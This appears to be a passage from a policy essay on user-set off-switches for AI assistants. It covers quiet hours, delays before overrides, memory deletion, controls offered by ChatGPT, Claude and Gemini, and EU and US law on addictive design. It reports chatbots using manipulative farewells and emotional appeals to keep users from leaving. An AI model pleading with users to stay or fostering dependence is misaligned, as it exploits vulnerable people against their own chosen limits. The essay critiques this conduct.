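The override should also be a button outside the chat. Otherwise, users would have to negotiate with a product that is very good at conversation. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes a sensible arrangement for teenagers' accounts. Parents can change some settings by asking ChatGPT, but they have to manage quiet hours, when the teenager can't use it, in the settings menu.

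### What "off" should cover

Once a user switches an assistant off, it should stay off until the user turns it back on or a date the user chose arrives, because Facebook's seven-day default reopened some accounts whose owners were trying to stay away. A software update, a new model or a login through another service should not switch the assistant back on. If someone has turned off voice and the company later launches a talking avatar, the avatar should be off by default.

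People who restrict one app often move to another, so the off-switch should cover every device, voice mode, notifications and, if the user wants, copies of the assistant in other software. A company can do this across its own products through a single account, but it can't switch off a rival's assistant. Complete coverage would need a control in the phone or browser, like the app that blocked the whole internet on participants' iPhones.

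Assistants that work on their own raise a problem that social media did not. A user may set one to research a topic for an hour and then go to bed. A notification at 11 pm that the results are ready gives the user a reason to return. The off setting should therefore have the user choose in advance whether such tasks finish silently or pause.

The chatbot and the screens around it should not use emotional appeals to keep someone from leaving, since manipulative farewells kept people talking after they had said goodbye. The same applies to account-deletion pages and later emails. A product can reasonably give users information they need before leaving, such as a warning that a document is unsaved, but not a reminder of the love they shared with a chatbot.

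Users should also be able to export and delete the assistant's memory separately from switching the assistant off. The evidence comes from Reddit posts in which people who had lost companions described saving chat logs and trying to rebuild the personality elsewhere. A shared history seems to be part of what keeps people attached. Someone who wants a month off needs the memory to stay intact, as the 2018 quitters' Facebook profiles did, while someone leaving for good may want it deleted so there is nothing to go back to. But exporting the memory makes the companion easier to recreate on a rival product, which is a drawback for people trying to loosen an attachment.

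People attached to a chatbot should have the option to quit gradually, because some users grieved intensely when a company suddenly changed or withdrew their companion. They might start at 90 minutes a day and cut 15 minutes each week, staying at any level longer if they choose. This requirement has less support than the others, since the German phone experiment didn't clearly favour cutting down over stopping. Quitting gradually also depends on the chatbot letting users leave quietly, since they have to end a conversation every day.

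### Keeping the work functions

Users should be able to keep an assistant's work functions and switch off its social ones, because most people in the ChatGPT experiment used it mainly for productivity. Sorting conversations by topic would be unreliable, since help with a difficult email to a sister is both a work task and a personal one. Switches for features would be cruder but easier to understand. A user could turn off voice, roleplay, personal memories and unprompted messages. OpenAI already gives parents separate switches for voice mode and saved memories, so separate switches are feasible.

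In the ChatGPT experiment, participants rarely chatted about personal matters, yet two weeks without AI seem to have left them slightly less lonely. If this was because they went back to asking relatives and colleagues for everyday help, switching off only the social features would have changed very little for them. Someone who wants more contact with people might do better to turn off recipes and advice but keep coding help. The off-switch should therefore let users choose which functions to turn off together.

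### From Sunday's setting to Wednesday night

Suppose Ines, a translator, uses an assistant all day for drafts and often tells it her worries after 11 pm. On Sunday afternoon she switches off conversation, voice and notifications from 11 pm to 7 am, keeps the translation and document tools on, and chooses a two-minute wait. The settings page lists the devices and programs the rule will cover. She includes the assistant in her email program, and the rule starts on Monday.

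On Wednesday at 11:40 pm, after an argument with her sister, she opens the app on her phone. She sees her own rule, buttons to close the app or start the wait, and a crisis line link that works immediately. The assistant doesn't greet her or ask what is wrong. If she opens her laptop, she sees the same screen and countdown.

When the two minutes are up, Ines has to tap again to open the chat, so if she has gone to brush her teeth, the limit stays in place. If she does tap, she can talk for that one session, and the limit returns on Thursday night. If she decides that 11 pm was too early, she can move the start to midnight, but the new time applies from the next day. If she asks the assistant in her email to draft a message to her sister, it writes the draft. If she then starts talking about the argument, it shows the same screen as the app.

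The wait would not stop Ines every time. In the Danish trial, teenagers gave up 27.6 percent of their attempts to open social media after a six-second wait, and their visits fell by 59 percent. These figures imply that they also tried about 43 percent less often, since 0.57 × 0.724 is about 0.41, the share of visits that remained. If Ines had been having 20 late conversations a month and responded like the teenagers, she would try about 11 times, turn back 3 times and have 8 conversations. An upset adult who wants to talk may respond quite differently from a teenager opening TikTok. The teenagers' remaining visits also became longer, so their total time fell by only 36 percent.

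### Objections to an off-switch

A limit that users set for themselves and can override is hard to call paternalistic, but a default limit is more debatable. Allcott and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could require companies to prompt users regularly to set limits, or even introduce default limits that users can adjust or turn off. Defaults would reach people who never open the settings but would also inconvenience the many people who are content with their use. Until someone measures overuse of AI assistants, a prompt is easier to justify than a default limit.

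Even a limit that people set for themselves can conflict with their later judgement. Ines set hers on Sunday because she wanted more sleep, but on Wednesday night she wants to talk, and the limit may be wrong for that night. A short wait before she can override it gives some weight to both judgements.

Lost productivity is a good reason to reject a switch that turns everything off at once. The ChatGPT experiment did not measure how much people got done without AI, and some software developers refused to give up AI for even half their tasks. Keeping the work functions on avoids most of this loss. But people whose employer expects them to use AI, or controls the settings in their office software, would still need the employer's agreement before they could switch anything off.

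A badly designed off-switch could do the most harm to people who rely on AI for emotional support or accessibility. A blind user may need voice mode and image descriptions, and someone with dyslexia may want help with every email. The experiments offer little guidance on these users because they mostly enrolled people willing to give up the product for a modest payment. The switch should therefore leave accessibility functions on unless the user chooses to turn them off too, and nobody else should be able to impose a limit on an adult's private account. In the trial with first-year students, a chatbot eased negative mood but not loneliness, though someone with nobody to text may still have good reason to keep using one.

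Companies may fear that an easy exit will drive users away. In the phone study, people with the limit tool used the six apps less but came to think better of their phones. The effect on a company's finances depends largely on how it earns money. Advertising brings in more when people stay longer, while a subscriber on a flat fee costs less to serve when they use the product less, but may also be more likely to cancel. Companies' good intentions are least reliable when a tactic works without annoying anyone, as the "one more thing" farewell did. A company that gives up such a tactic alone may lose users' time to rivals that keep it, so an industry-wide rule would be more dependable.

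### What the products offer

ChatGPT began showing break reminders during long sessions on 4 August 2025, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI said at the time that "our goal isn't to hold your attention" and that it did not measure success by time spent. OpenAI decides when and how the reminders appear, so they do not meet the first requirement, that the user choose the limit. They also appear during use, and such reminders have worked less well than making users wait before an app opens.

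OpenAI offers a real block to teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. During quiet hours set by the parent, they can't use ChatGPT at all, including ChatGPT Work, which carries out tasks. The teenager can end the arrangement at any time by unlinking the accounts, but this notifies the parent. The experiments used a delay to discourage people from overriding a block, whereas here the deterrent is that the parent finds out. No one seems to have tested how well that works.

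Claude's controls come closer to letting adults set binding limits on their own use. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced them in July 2026 alongside a dashboard of past use. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users can set a reminder that appears after a chosen amount of daily use, and quiet hours for particular days. Both apply on the web, the desktop app and phones. But "neither is a hard lock", and a user who opens Claude during quiet hours can press "Continue" immediately. The evidence suggests that a small change, adding a wait to that button, would make a large difference.

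The dashboard might help people who underestimate their use, but Anthropic generates the recap only when a user visits the page, and those people have little reason to look. The recap also has no switch of its own. To turn it off, a user has to stop Claude from generating memory from past chats, and some people would want to control the two separately.

On an Android phone, an adult can set a timer for Google's Gemini app, as for other apps, and parents can turn Gemini off for a child through Family Link, Google's parental control service. But users can override Android's built-in timers immediately, as Allcott and colleagues point out, and a timer on the app doesn't limit Gemini in Gmail or Google Search.

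| Control | Who sets it | What happens at the limit | Requirement it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminders | OpenAI | A suggestion to take a break | Limits chosen in advance |
| ChatGPT quiet hours for linked teenagers | Parent or guardian | ChatGPT is unavailable | Limits chosen by the user |
| Claude break reminders and quiet hours | User | A reminder that the user can dismiss | A wait before an override |
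| Android timer on the Gemini app | User | The app closes, but the user can override at once | A wait, and coverage of embedded copies |

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should support users' ties with other people and not encourage emotional reliance. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should not foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's genuine interest. As written, these rules forbid a model from pleading with users to stay when they try to leave. But they don't guarantee that models will comply, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its 4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of emotional dependency. Researchers could check compliance by running the farewell test used on companion apps on ordinary assistants and publishing the results for each new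 model.

### Laws and court rulings

The first American laws on AI companions rely mainly on reminders and safety procedures. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human and should take a break. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a similar notice that the companion is not human for users of all ages, but no suggestion to take a break. Both also require procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. As passed, neither law requires companions to offer user-set limits, a delay or a quiet exit. Ines could talk from 11 pm until 1:30 am every night without reaching California's three-hour mark.

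European regulators have been more critical of reminders. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and autoplay, breached the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. The reminders on ChatGPT and Claude are also easy to dismiss, so the Commission's reasoning supports requiring a wait before an override. But the finding was only preliminary, and it concerned a social media platform rather than an AI assistant.

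The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that it and the proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), services would have to let adults disable features that encourage compulsive use, whether the company designed them to do so or could reasonably have foreseen it. The relevant article covers autoplay, streaks and "certain AI interactions" (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). That could give users a legal right to switch off some of a chatbot's social features and keep the rest.

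The proposal also comes closest to a rule against pleading, because it would ban repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, though a single "one more thing" might not count as repeated. A broader ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to every business with an online interface, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues' *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), so a company could break the law by manipulating someone into a longer chat, even if that person bought nothing. The proposal would also forbid interface designs that undermine compliance, which might include hiding the off-switch.

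A right to disable features would not by itself give users quiet hours, a delay before an override or a way to stop gradually. The features would also stay on until someone turned them off. The Commission considered but rejected having them off by default, partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that the choices will be confusing and that people will learn to click them away, as they did with cookie banners. Among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted such features to be opt-in. That group was not neutral, but the experiments also suggest that few people will look for a switch.

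The European Parliament and the EU's member governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after the law enters into force. Fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Kitson (2026), in *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, quotes the consumer group Euroconsumers' warning that strong rules "only matter if they are properly enforced".

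American courts may create a different kind of pressure. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found in K.G.M. v. Meta that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. Allcott and colleagues describe it as the first social media addiction case to reach trial, with thousands more pending. The verdict doesn't require any off-switch features, but it gives companies a financial reason to consider them. The same reasoning could be hard to apply to a chatbot that pleads with users to stay, because the company may never have decided to make it do so. If the pleading came from the model's training, a court might have to decide whether the company should have tested how the chatbot responds when users say goodbye.
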